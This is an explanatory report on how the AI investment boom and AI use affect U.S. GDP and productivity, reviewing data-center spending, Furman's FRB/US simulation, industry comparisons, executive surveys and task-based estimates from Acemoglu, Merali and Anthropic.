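Other construction has fallen much more. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on nonresidential construction, apart from data centers and power, fell 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell 22%, and offices and warehouses fell 13% each. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. These declines are consistent with AI drawing money and workers away from other projects, but they could have other causes. Remote work, for example, may have reduced demand for offices.

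AI investment can also push up prices for everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that demand from data centers had raised the price of memory chips and other inputs. Together with higher software prices, these increases raised overall inflation.

Estimates of AI's contribution can also understate its effect. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, points out that hopes for AI have raised share prices, and that people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. The accounts record the extra spending as consumer spending, so none of the estimates in the table of AI's contributions includes it.

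### Furman's attempt at a counterfactual

In November 2026 Furman estimated both kinds of indirect effect with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main public model of the American economy. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. As he explains in *What If?*, he first added a correction to every equation so that the model reproduced what actually happened in each quarter. He then changed only the amount companies spent on data centers and had the model recalculate everything else.

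Furman measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed 75% of it went on imports, which leaves domestic spending of about 0.3% of GDP. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to the stronger economy, which discourages housing and other investment.

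| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | Data centers alone | Data centers and higher share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Level of GDP | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Unemployment rate (percentage points) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Furman's estimates are for the level of GDP after a little more than two years. They amount to about 0.13 points of growth a year for data centers alone and 0.27 points including the stock market. The Fed's 0.73 points is an annual rate for one quarter, so it corresponds to a rise of about 0.18% in the level of GDP. That one-quarter rise is more than half of Furman's total for data centers, partly because Soto and colleagues include all software and Furman includes none.

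If data center spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom. If the spending and the share price gains disappear instead, growth in Furman's simulation is about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

Furman cautions that FRB/US tends to produce small effects, partly because economists estimated its equations in calmer times. It also models supply chains and the financial system poorly, so it could badly underestimate the damage from a stock market crash. The results depend heavily on the import share, which Furman thinks may be higher than 75%. A higher share would make the effect of data centers even smaller.

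The simulation deliberately leaves out any gains from using AI, so Furman's 0.6% is an estimate of the boom's effect on demand. It would be the same even if the data centers turned out to be useless, as long as investors did not yet know that. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the evidence debatable.

### How sales of AI services enter GDP

Once a data center is running, its owner can sell computing or AI services. Carpinelli and colleagues list four kinds of sale that add to GDP directly:

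| Example | Where it appears in GDP |
|---|---|
| Someone buys a personal ChatGPT subscription | Consumer spending |
| An AI company rents computers to train a new model | Investment, as research and development |
| A government department runs AI on a commercial cloud | Government spending |
| A foreign company uses a data center in the United States | Exports |

Training counts as investment even if the model fails and the company never releases it. AI revenue, like data center construction, can therefore reflect spending that has not yet benefited anyone. When an AI company uses investors' money to rent computers, the cloud provider's revenue rises even if no customer has bought anything from the AI company.

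Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales from new data centers to add about as much to GDP as the investment in them did. In their example, a rack of 72 AI chips costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one. At those prices the rack would pay for itself in five to nine months.

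That calculation assumes that customers rent the rack all year and pay the listed price, though large customers often negotiate their own contracts. It also assumes that most of the services go to final users rather than to other businesses. The tech companies' overall finances look less favorable. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Lenzu, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest American tech companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, for the first time. This could happen even if every data center paid off quickly, because the companies were expanding so fast.

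AI equipment also becomes obsolete quickly. GDP counts a replacement server as new investment and doesn't subtract the lost value of the old one. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect data centers to raise GDP much more than net income, which subtracts that loss.

GDP doesn't separately count AI that a business buys for use in its own work, just as it doesn't separately count the fabric in a coat. GDP is the sum of each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. Suppose a law firm sells $1,000 of services to households and buys nothing from other companies, then starts paying an AI company $100. The payment lowers the law firm's value added by $100 and raises the AI company's by the same amount, so it doesn't change GDP by itself.

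| | No AI | AI, same sales | AI, higher sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's sales | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Payment for AI | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Law firm's value added | $1,000 | $900 | $1,100 |
| AI company's value added | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| **GDP** | **$1,000** | **$1,000** | **$1,200** |

If the law firm's sales stay the same, $100 of value added moves from law to AI and GDP doesn't change. The firm may need fewer people, and GDP will rise if those who leave produce something elsewhere. If AI instead lets the firm serve more clients with the same staff, GDP rises by $200, twice what the AI company earned. The AI company has the same revenue in both cases.

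AI companies' revenue is growing quickly, and Carollo and colleagues found that it had become a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is total sales, including sales to other businesses, so it can count the same work more than once. If an AI company earns $100 and pays $60 of it to a cloud provider, their combined sales are $160, but they add only $100 to GDP.

AI companies' revenue measures how much customers spend on AI, but not how much more they produce with it. Those gains would appear in the output of the industries that buy AI. For example, extra output from a law firm would appear in the figures for legal services, and a manufacturer's gains would appear in those for manufacturing.

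## Testing whether AI caused a rise in productivity

American labor productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did before the pandemic, by about 1.1 percentage points a year in Luck's figures. Several explanations are consistent with the national totals, so economists look for more specific signs of AI's effect. If AI caused the increase, productivity growth should have sped up after firms began using AI, and the industries that use it most should have gained most. Executives should also be able to describe gains at their own firms.

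### Whether AI came early enough

In a November 2026 Federal Reserve Board paper, Carollo and colleagues concluded that the pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. They think that it probably reflects developments already under way, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They finished most of their analysis in June, before BLS published the strong third-quarter figures.

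As Syverson noted, the acceleration began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and businesses then took time to adopt such tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 5% of American businesses, with 9% of workers, used AI in February 2024. If those businesses also produced 9% of output, their productivity would have had to grow about 12 percentage points a year faster than before to account for the 1.1-point rise in national productivity growth.

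The answer depends on what counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues point out that estimates of how many firms use it differ more than tenfold. Their survey found 78% of American firms using some form of AI around the end of 2025, while the Census Bureau's figure for December was 18%. They asked about technologies including robotics and machine learning for data processing, some of which firms had used for years. Older AI could therefore have contributed to a rise in productivity that began before ChatGPT. Employees may also use chatbots at work without their employer knowing, in which case surveys of firms would date the start of AI use too late.

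Testing when productivity growth picked up can also miss a later change in its cause. Suppose that new businesses and job switching added 0.7 points to productivity growth in 2023 but nothing by 2026, while AI's contribution rose from nothing to 0.7 points. Productivity would grow at the same pace throughout, and a test based only on when the pickup began would miss AI's contribution in 2026. Carollo and colleagues provide strong evidence that generative AI didn't start the pickup, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI now helps sustain it.

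### Comparing changes between industries

Timing can mislead in the other direction too, because productivity may speed up after a technology arrives for unrelated reasons, such as a recovery in demand. Economists try to remove these other influences by comparing industries that use a lot of AI with industries that use little. The usual method is difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (change in AI-using industries) − (change in other industries)

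The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is a simple example. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compares growth in the sector's output per worker with growth in the whole economy. The last column and last row of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Growth in output per worker | Yearly average, 2010–2026 | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Change (points) |
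|---|---|---|---|
| Information sector | 7.68% | 13.70% | +6.02 |
| Whole economy | 1.22% | 2.17% | +0.95 |
| **Difference (points)** | **6.46** | **11.53** | **+5.07** |

The information sector grew 11.5 points faster than the whole economy in the latest year. It already grew about 6.5 points a year faster on average, so the estimate of AI's effect is the remaining five points or so. The estimate would probably be slightly higher if the earlier average excluded the latest year and the figures for the whole economy excluded the information sector.

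The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of real GDP. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker.

Faster productivity growth in the information sector would not necessarily be a gain from using AI. The sector includes data centers, which need very few workers for the equipment they contain. Building more of them raises the sector's output per worker through capital deepening, even if customers gain nothing from the AI they rent. A single year of fast growth may also have causes unrelated to AI.

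Difference-in-differences assumes that without AI, growth in both groups would have changed by the same amount. One group can have always grown faster, because the method subtracts each group's usual growth rate. But the estimate can be badly wrong if something else affected the groups differently at about the time AI arrived. Researchers can check for some of these problems by pretending that AI arrived in an earlier year, say 2015, and repeating the calculation. If they find an "effect" in 2015 too, growth in the two groups was already changing by different amounts before AI arrived.

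### The Bureau of Economic Analysis study

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) applied the method to the whole private economy. They ranked 19 sectors by the share of businesses that reported using AI in Census Bureau surveys and called the top quarter AI-intensive. In their main ranking, for 2022, these sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, management of companies, and education.

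BEA and BLS publish more detailed productivity figures, for 61 private industries, and 11 of these belong to the five AI-intensive sectors. Highfill and Samuels compared average growth in 1998–2021 with average growth in 2022–2023 for 38 outcomes, ranging from TFP to the pay of young workers. For each outcome they estimated

growth = industry's usual rate + effect of the year + β × (AI-intensive, 2022 or later) + error

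The term in brackets equals one for AI-intensive industries in 2022 and 2023 and zero otherwise. β is the estimated effect, and simple averages reproduce it:

| Average growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| **Estimated effect on TFP growth** | | | **+2.15** |
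| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 |
| **Estimated effect on labor productivity growth** | | | **+1.30** |

Highfill and Samuels conclude from this baseline that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs. Yet labor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew almost exactly as fast as before. Nearly all of the 1.30-point difference comes from a slowdown in the other industries. Crediting AI with this difference assumes that the AI-intensive industries would have slowed just as much without it.

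The recovery from the pandemic is a plausible alternative explanation. Hotels, restaurants and airlines, which are all in the comparison group, had lost many workers and were hiring again in 2022. In the comparison group, growth in labor added 0.94 points a year to output growth in 2022–2023, up from 0.07 points before. In the AI-intensive industries, labor's contribution rose only from 0.74 to 0.86 points. Because this rise was smaller, the study estimates that AI saves labor, even though labor's contribution in those industries was slightly higher than before AI.

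The result also depends on which year's AI use determines the ranking. Highfill and Samuels repeated the analysis with AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, to focus on early adopters. The table gives the estimates in percentage points of growth per year, with standard errors in parentheses to indicate how much each estimate could vary by chance.

| Outcome | Ranked by AI use in 2022 | Ranked by AI use in 2018 |
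|---|---|---|
| TFP | 2.15 (0.60) | 0.91 (0.99) |
| Labor productivity | 1.30 (0.70) | 0.55 (0.59) |
| Contribution of labor to output growth | −0.76 (0.24) | −0.86 (0.25) |
| Contribution of purchased materials, energy and services | −1.65 (0.59) | −1.02 (0.89) |
| Contribution of capital | −0.46 (0.37) | −0.42 (0.30) |
| Output growth | −0.72 (0.77) | −1.39 (0.68) |

In the baseline, the TFP estimate is statistically significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate this large less than 1% of the time. The labor productivity estimate is significant only at the 10% level. With the 2018 ranking, neither estimate is significant even at the 10% level.

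The two rankings share four of their five AI-intensive sectors, but replacing education with finance and insurance cuts the estimated effect on TFP by more than half. With so few sectors in the AI-intensive group, anything unusual in one of them can look like an effect of AI. The second set of estimates doesn't rule out an effect either, because its 95% range for TFP runs from about −1.2 to 3.0 points, which includes the baseline estimate.

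Testing 38 outcomes makes false positives likely. If AI had no effect on any of them, about two would still pass a 5% test by chance (38 × 0.05 = 1.9). In the baseline 14 passed, and with the 2018 ranking ten did. That is too many to dismiss as luck, but the outcomes overlap. For example, the contributions of college-educated labor, other labor and total labor all passed, and the last is the sum of the other two. An uneven recovery from the pandemic could produce many such results at once, and significance tests could not distinguish it from an effect of AI.

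The data on AI use are also thin. In 2022, a sector qualified as AI-intensive if at least about 7% of its businesses reported using AI, and Highfill and Samuels counted businesses that had tested AI without adopting it. Across the economy, 25% of businesses didn't know whether they used AI, almost five times as many as said they did. If AI users produced a fifth of output in the AI-intensive industries, their TFP would have had to grow almost 11 percentage points a year faster to account for the estimated effect. Part of that effect could come from companies that make AI, because Highfill and Samuels did not separate them from companies that use it.

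The study also stops at the end of 2023, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and weights small and large industries equally. Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary and list several checks they haven't yet made. The baseline result is a reason to repeat the analysis with later data, but it can't support a claim that AI caused the national pickup.

### Industries more exposed to AI

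Luck also compared industries and found no sign of an effect from AI. In his analysis for CSIS, the think tank where he works, he used six measures of how much of an industry's work AI could do or is used for. One measure came from Anthropic's data on about two million conversations with its Claude models. None of the six predicted which industries' growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022, or which industries' productivity growth sped up through 2024, the latest year with detailed industry figures.

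Luck then tested his own explanation, that companies were shedding surplus workers. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. This relationship remained when he controlled for each measure of AI exposure, and the AI measures still did not predict the slowdown.

The link between surplus workers and hours is better evidence than the national totals that Luck also relies on. But the article doesn't report whether surplus workers also predict which industries' productivity accelerated, so his explanation of the productivity acceleration still rests on those totals.

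Errors in the data could also create such a link. Suppose an industry used 100 million hours of labor in both 2021 and 2023, but statisticians recorded 103 million for 2021. The industry would appear to have kept surplus workers in 2021 and then shed them. If Luck's measure of surplus workers uses the recorded hours for 2021, errors like this would make his result look stronger. He could reduce the problem by measuring the surplus and the later slowdown from separate sources.

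Luck says his null result rules out effects of AI large enough to move whole industries by 2024. The size of the effects it can rule out depends on how precise the estimates are. In the BEA study's baseline, the standard error for labor productivity growth was 0.7 percentage points, so a researcher testing at the 5% level would fail to detect a true effect of one point a year about 70% of the time. If the AI-intensive industries produced a third of GDP, such an effect would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth, almost half of the acceleration in BLS's long comparison. A study could easily find no significant effect even if AI caused much of the acceleration. Anyone who cites a null result should therefore give the largest effect that the data still allow.

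Even a precise estimate of zero effect would not rule out gains that all industries shared. If AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point everywhere, a comparison of industries would find no effect. Gains at a few firms could also be too small to show up in an industry's average. Data that end in 2024 can't rule out later gains, which matters more than usual because AI has improved so much since then.

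Gains can also show up in the wrong industry when statisticians mistake a lower price for lower output. Suppose a law firm charges a manufacturer $100 for legal work, then uses AI to do the same work in half the hours and halves its fee. Legal output appears to fall along with the hours, so measured productivity in law doesn't change. The manufacturer has the same sales but spends $50 less on services, so its value added rises by $50. The gain from AI is recorded in manufacturing, which is less exposed to AI, and a comparison of the two industries would make it look as if AI had held back the law firm.

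Soto and colleagues warn of this problem in their own comparison of sectors, which uses more recent figures. They sorted sectors into three groups:

| AI exposure | Sectors |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale trade, retail trade, manufacturing, education and health |
| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

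Productivity has grown faster in sectors more exposed to AI, but Soto and colleagues found that the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time. They suggest watching whether the gap between the high and low groups widens. A gap that has always existed is not evidence that AI raised productivity, since software companies and banks may have improved faster than builders for many other reasons.

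The broad groups may also hide changes within them. Output per worker grew 13.7% in the information sector, but the high-exposure group includes two other sectors that employ many more people. The choice of grouping could affect the result too. Soto and colleagues put finance in the high group and education in the medium one, which is closer to the BEA study's weaker alternative than to its baseline.

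### What executives report

Surveys of firms avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask directly what AI changed. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. Their staff checked the identities of the American executives, who were unpaid. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

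Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29% in total. For American firms it was between 0.24% and 0.29%, or less than 0.1 points a year, roughly an eighth of the 0.7-point acceleration in BLS's figures.

Executives chose among five answers, which the researchers converted to numbers. They counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%, so a 30% gain counted as 7.5%. An executive who suspected a gain of 0.3% might well have answered "no impact". The average is therefore rough, but it would probably still reveal a large effect at most firms.

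The executives expected much more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%. American executives predicted about 2.3%. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in these surveys have forecast their firms' sales and employment well. Forecasting AI's effect is harder, because an executive never sees how the firm would have done without AI. If the American prediction is right, AI will add about 0.75 percentage points a year to productivity growth at existing firms, enough to matter in the national figures.

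Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is not enough to show that AI raised productivity, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the British data, AI users were larger, paid better and produced more per worker. Their productivity had also grown faster in 2025. AI probably explains little of that faster growth, since 89% of British executives reported no effect from AI. A more likely explanation is that well-run firms both grow faster and adopt new tools sooner.

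Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year at firms that adopt AI, both before and after they adopt it, and by 1% at other firms. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would suggest that AI added two percentage points to growth, even if it had no effect. Difference-in-differences would correctly give an estimate of zero, because the gap was the same before adoption. But if the adopters' growth had already been rising, from 1% to 2% to 3%, the next increase could look like an effect of AI even with that method.

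The survey of American financial executives that Bove described found larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, had 748 responses from about the same months. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and from those answers they calculated

implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

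| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues describe this gap as a difference between perceived and measured productivity, although the "measured" figure also comes from the executives' own answers, not from company accounts. The same people therefore gave inconsistent estimates, and either could be wrong.

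Baslandze and colleagues support their view that revenue lags behind the gains by pointing out that the reported gain for 2025 equals the implied gain for 2026. However, the 2026 figure was a forecast. Researchers could check it by repeating the survey and asking whether revenue actually rose.

Some of the perceived gain may never increase revenue. If AI saves a company's staff 2% of their time but the company wins no new orders and cuts no jobs, its output per worker doesn't change. An executive who sees people finish tasks faster may still report a gain. Experiments on single tasks have a similar weakness, since they measure the time saved and not what workers do with it.

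The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Baslandze and colleagues' implied gain of 0.6% in 2025 is almost as large as the acceleration in BLS's figures, and their reported gain of 1.8% is more than twice as large as that acceleration. American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years. Different questions may explain part of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, while the 1.8% came from a broader question about output per worker. Quoting only one survey is misleading when the average depends so much on the wording.

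Even an accurate figure for revenue can overstate the national gain in productivity. Suppose AI helps one bakery write better advertisements, and the bakery wins $10,000 of sales from a competitor across the street. If neither changes its staff, revenue per worker rises at the first and falls at the second, but together they sell the same amount of bread. The survey may have this problem, because the firms with the largest implied gains tended to be those that invested in AI to improve their products or to reach customers more effectively. Better products are a gain for the economy, but some of the extra customers may have come from rivals. Revenue can also understate the gain, because a firm that uses AI to cut its prices may produce more without earning more.

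The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls with investors. Those companies may be describing real gains, but executives also have a reason to exaggerate, because their companies benefit if investors think they are using AI well. Executives have less reason to promote their companies in the surveys.

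Another test is whether firms that spend more on AI gain more. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms investing in AI had implied productivity gains one percentage point higher in 2025 than firms that did not. Among the investing firms, however, they found no statistically significant link between the amount spent and the gain that year. Spending is a poor measure of how much a firm uses AI, because a small firm can make heavy use of a cheap subscription while a large one spends millions on a system its staff rarely use. Hours of use would be a better measure, and company accounts would be a better source for the productivity gains than the executives' own estimates.

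## Estimating the economy-wide gain from time saved on tasks

Firms and industries change for many reasons at once, which makes AI's part in any gain hard to isolate. Single tasks are easier to study, because a researcher can give AI to some people and not to others and time both groups. Some economists therefore estimate how much time AI saves on each task, then add up the savings across the economy. They can do this even if AI hasn't yet visibly affected GDP, but their estimates of the gain over a decade range from less than 1% to about 20%.

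### Adding up savings with Hulten's theorem

The usual formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes,

TFP gain = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …

where s is the cost of a task as a share of GDP and c is the fraction of that cost that AI saves. Suppose bookkeeping costs 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The same bookkeeping then frees resources worth 0.2% of GDP, which can produce something else, so TFP rises by about 0.2%.

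AI saves mostly labor, while the office and the computers cost as much as before. Economists therefore usually write

TFP gain = share of tasks AI affects × labor saved on those tasks × labor's share of their cost

As in growth accounting, the weights are right only if what firms pay for a task matches what it adds to production. The estimate also requires that people whose time AI frees find equally productive work, and that the savings are small, because a task's share of spending changes once the task becomes much cheaper.

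The result is a level effect, and the theorem doesn't specify how long it takes to arrive. A 20% gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over ten years, and about 0.9 points if it takes twenty.

### How two economists got 0.66% and 20%

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American TFP by at most about 0.66% over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks AI would save 27% of labor costs, a figure he took from early experiments with call-center workers and writers.

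*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used the same framework and got 19.9%, thirty times as much. This equals the share of exposed tasks only by coincidence. The new inputs came from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali gave each participant one of 13 language models, or none, and paid a fixed sum per task. People with AI earned 81.3% more per minute because they finished faster, and expert graders gave their work an average mark of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for work done without AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%.

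Merali assumed that this trend would continue, and used the fifth year to represent the whole decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

That is a gain of 175.1% over people working without AI. The table compares the two calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali | Merali's divided by Acemoglu's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% | 1 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 100% | 4.3 |
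| Gain per task with existing models | 27% | 81.3% | 3.0 |
| Gain after future improvement in models | 27% | 175.1% | 2.2 more |
| Labor's share of cost | about 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **19.9%** | **30** |

Merali also attributes the 0.57 labor share to Acemoglu, but combining it with Acemoglu's other inputs gives 0.70%. Acemoglu's published total implies a labor share of about 0.53, though the difference hardly matters.

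If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would double in 35 years. At the growth rates projected for the decade, the doubling time would be about 34 years under Acemoglu's estimate and about 18 under Merali's.

The largest factor is whether firms will find AI worth using for every exposed task. Acemoglu's 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a system built around its own workplace. Merali replies, in effect, that running a language model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That seems the better assumption for writing a report. But people don't use a tool everywhere just because it is cheap. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that AI is used by at least 20% of workers on more than 40% of job tasks, but by at least half of workers on less than 3% of tasks.

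Acemoglu's assumption that AI's abilities stay fixed is less convincing. The models in the early experiments were far less capable than those of 2026, and a ten-year forecast has to allow for further progress. Merali allows for progress, but by extending a short trend a long way. The computing power used to train models grew about sixfold a year in Merali's sample, so the forecast requires it to grow more than 8,000-fold by the fifth year. The 20% figure is also an average for the decade, because it is calculated at the fifth year. The same calculation gives about 36% by the tenth year.

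Merali's calculation has a more basic problem, because 175.1% is a gain in output per hour and Hulten's theorem calls for a cost saving. The two are nearly equal when small. When AI cuts the time for a task by 2%, output per hour rises by 2.04%. But a 175.1% gain means that the task takes 64% less time, and no saving can exceed 100%. With 64% in the formula, the total is about 7%:

0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 = 0.072

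The theorem is only a rough guide for changes this large, and the estimated gain depends on σ, which measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. Merali's inputs imply a gain of about 8% if σ is 0, 9% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, and 12% if σ is 1. They give 19.9% only if σ is 2, meaning the economy can shift easily toward the tasks AI does well. At 9%, Merali's estimate is still about 13 times Acemoglu's.

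### Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic applied Hulten's theorem to 100,000 conversations with its Claude models. It had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI, and how long the user took with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved 80% of that time. Anthropic then matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation and weighted each task by the wages paid for it. It assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

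If everyone in the economy came to use the same models in this way over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. This estimate assumes that firms also invest in more capital as AI makes them more efficient. TFP would grow by an extra 1.08 points a year, or about 11% over the decade, which is 17 times Acemoglu's estimate.

An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast. Anthropic measured gains in logarithms, which suit large changes better than percentages, and the natural logarithm of five is about 1.6. If AI makes each task it covers five times as fast, it has to cover about 11% of all paid work (0.18 / 1.6) to raise labor productivity by 18 log points over the decade. Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of tasks is less than half of that, and he also uses a much smaller saving on each task.

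Claude's time estimates are rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, their rank correlation with the true times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That test covered only the time people take without AI. Anthropic had no real-world check on the time AI saves, and it notes that controlled experiments had typically found savings of 56% or less, and that in some cases AI slowed people down.

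Two months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) cut the company's estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* because Claude often fails. They multiplied the saving on each task by Claude's success rate, which was about two-thirds for tasks in the Claude app. They also estimated the gain if tasks within a job can't easily substitute for one another. The table shows the extra labor productivity growth in percentage points a year. The last column covers companies that connect Claude to their own software.

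| Assumption | Claude app | Companies' own software |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Some tasks fail | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of a job (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The cutoff for which tasks to count affects the estimate more than any of these corrections. The new sample had a million conversations, and Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. They explain in a footnote that they chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. With a cutoff of 15 conversations, the estimate rises to about five points a year. So the second study's 1.8 doesn't independently confirm the first, and the true figure could be well outside the range in the table.

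Anthropic sells Claude, and a high estimate could help it attract customers and investors. It also used its own model to estimate the times and judge whether each task had succeeded. However, the company published a correction that nearly halved its headline figure, along with data that outsiders can use to try other assumptions.

### Hours that workers say they save

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming instead survey a representative sample of American adults. They ask those who used generative AI for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it.

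According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), AI users surveyed in November 2024 reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including nonusers, the saving was 1.4%. The article uses wage data and a standard model of production to convert this into a potential productivity gain of 1.1% since 2022. Labor productivity grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). If the full potential gain had appeared in measured productivity, AI would have caused more than a quarter of that growth.

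The time saved has since increased from 1.62% of all hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later, according to the quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Only the increase adds to growth. With the same conversion as in 2024, the additional 0.54% of hours comes to about 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth in a year. That would be a noticeable part of recent growth, though well below Anthropic's original 1.8 points.

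The share of work hours saved by generative AI seems to have risen because more people use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in late 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of users gives a saving of about 5.7% of hours per user at the start and 5.6% at the end. Models improved greatly over that period, so this looks like evidence against Merali's assumption that better models keep raising the gain.

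However, this evidence is weak. The survey's highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone whose time saved rose from five hours a week to fifteen would give the same answer both times. People who took up AI recently may also have less use for it than early adopters, which would lower the average even if every early adopter now saves more time.

### Why task gains may not add up

Merali measured a gain equivalent to finishing a task in 45% less time. But workers report saving only about 2% of their hours, and most executives report no effect on sales per employee. Much of the gap between experiments and national figures exists because people use AI for so little of their work. The FRED Blog estimates that 6.3% of work hours involve generative AI. Even if people got 81.3% more done in each of those hours, as in Merali's experiment, they would save only about 5% of all hours.

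AI use could spread slowly. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. Appel and colleagues, however, calculate that Claude use per person could become equal across American states within two to five years. They base this on only three months of changes, and states could use AI equally but still use it for little.

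Checking and correcting AI's work also takes time, most of it outside the conversations that Anthropic studied. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, plus five minutes to check the result. If a third of attempts fail and the worker then has to start again by hand, the average is 37 minutes:

12 + 5 + (1/3 × 60) = 37

The saving falls from 80% to 38%. Appel and colleagues instead multiplied the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate, which gives an average of about 21 minutes. Their method works if workers know in advance which parts of the task AI can handle, but it overstates the saving if they discover the failures afterward.

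People can also make AI's work worse. In Merali's experiment, the best models alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks. People scored 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used. They improved the weak models' drafts but lowered the quality of the best models' work. A firm that only gives its staff a better model may therefore get faster work of the same quality.

Even a reliable time saving may not increase output. Secondary school teachers account for about 3% of Anthropic's original estimate, largely because AI helps them plan lessons. A teacher who plans faster still spends the same hours in the classroom, and won't teach more students unless the school changes its timetable. If the teacher uses the saved time to plan better lessons, students gain, but the headline productivity figure excludes public schools.

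Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. Someone whose employer doesn't know they use AI can finish early and relax, which benefits the worker but doesn't raise output. Bick expects this to be temporary, because firms will eventually notice and ask for more work. If he is right, some of the time savings that workers report now could turn into productivity growth later, even without further progress in AI.

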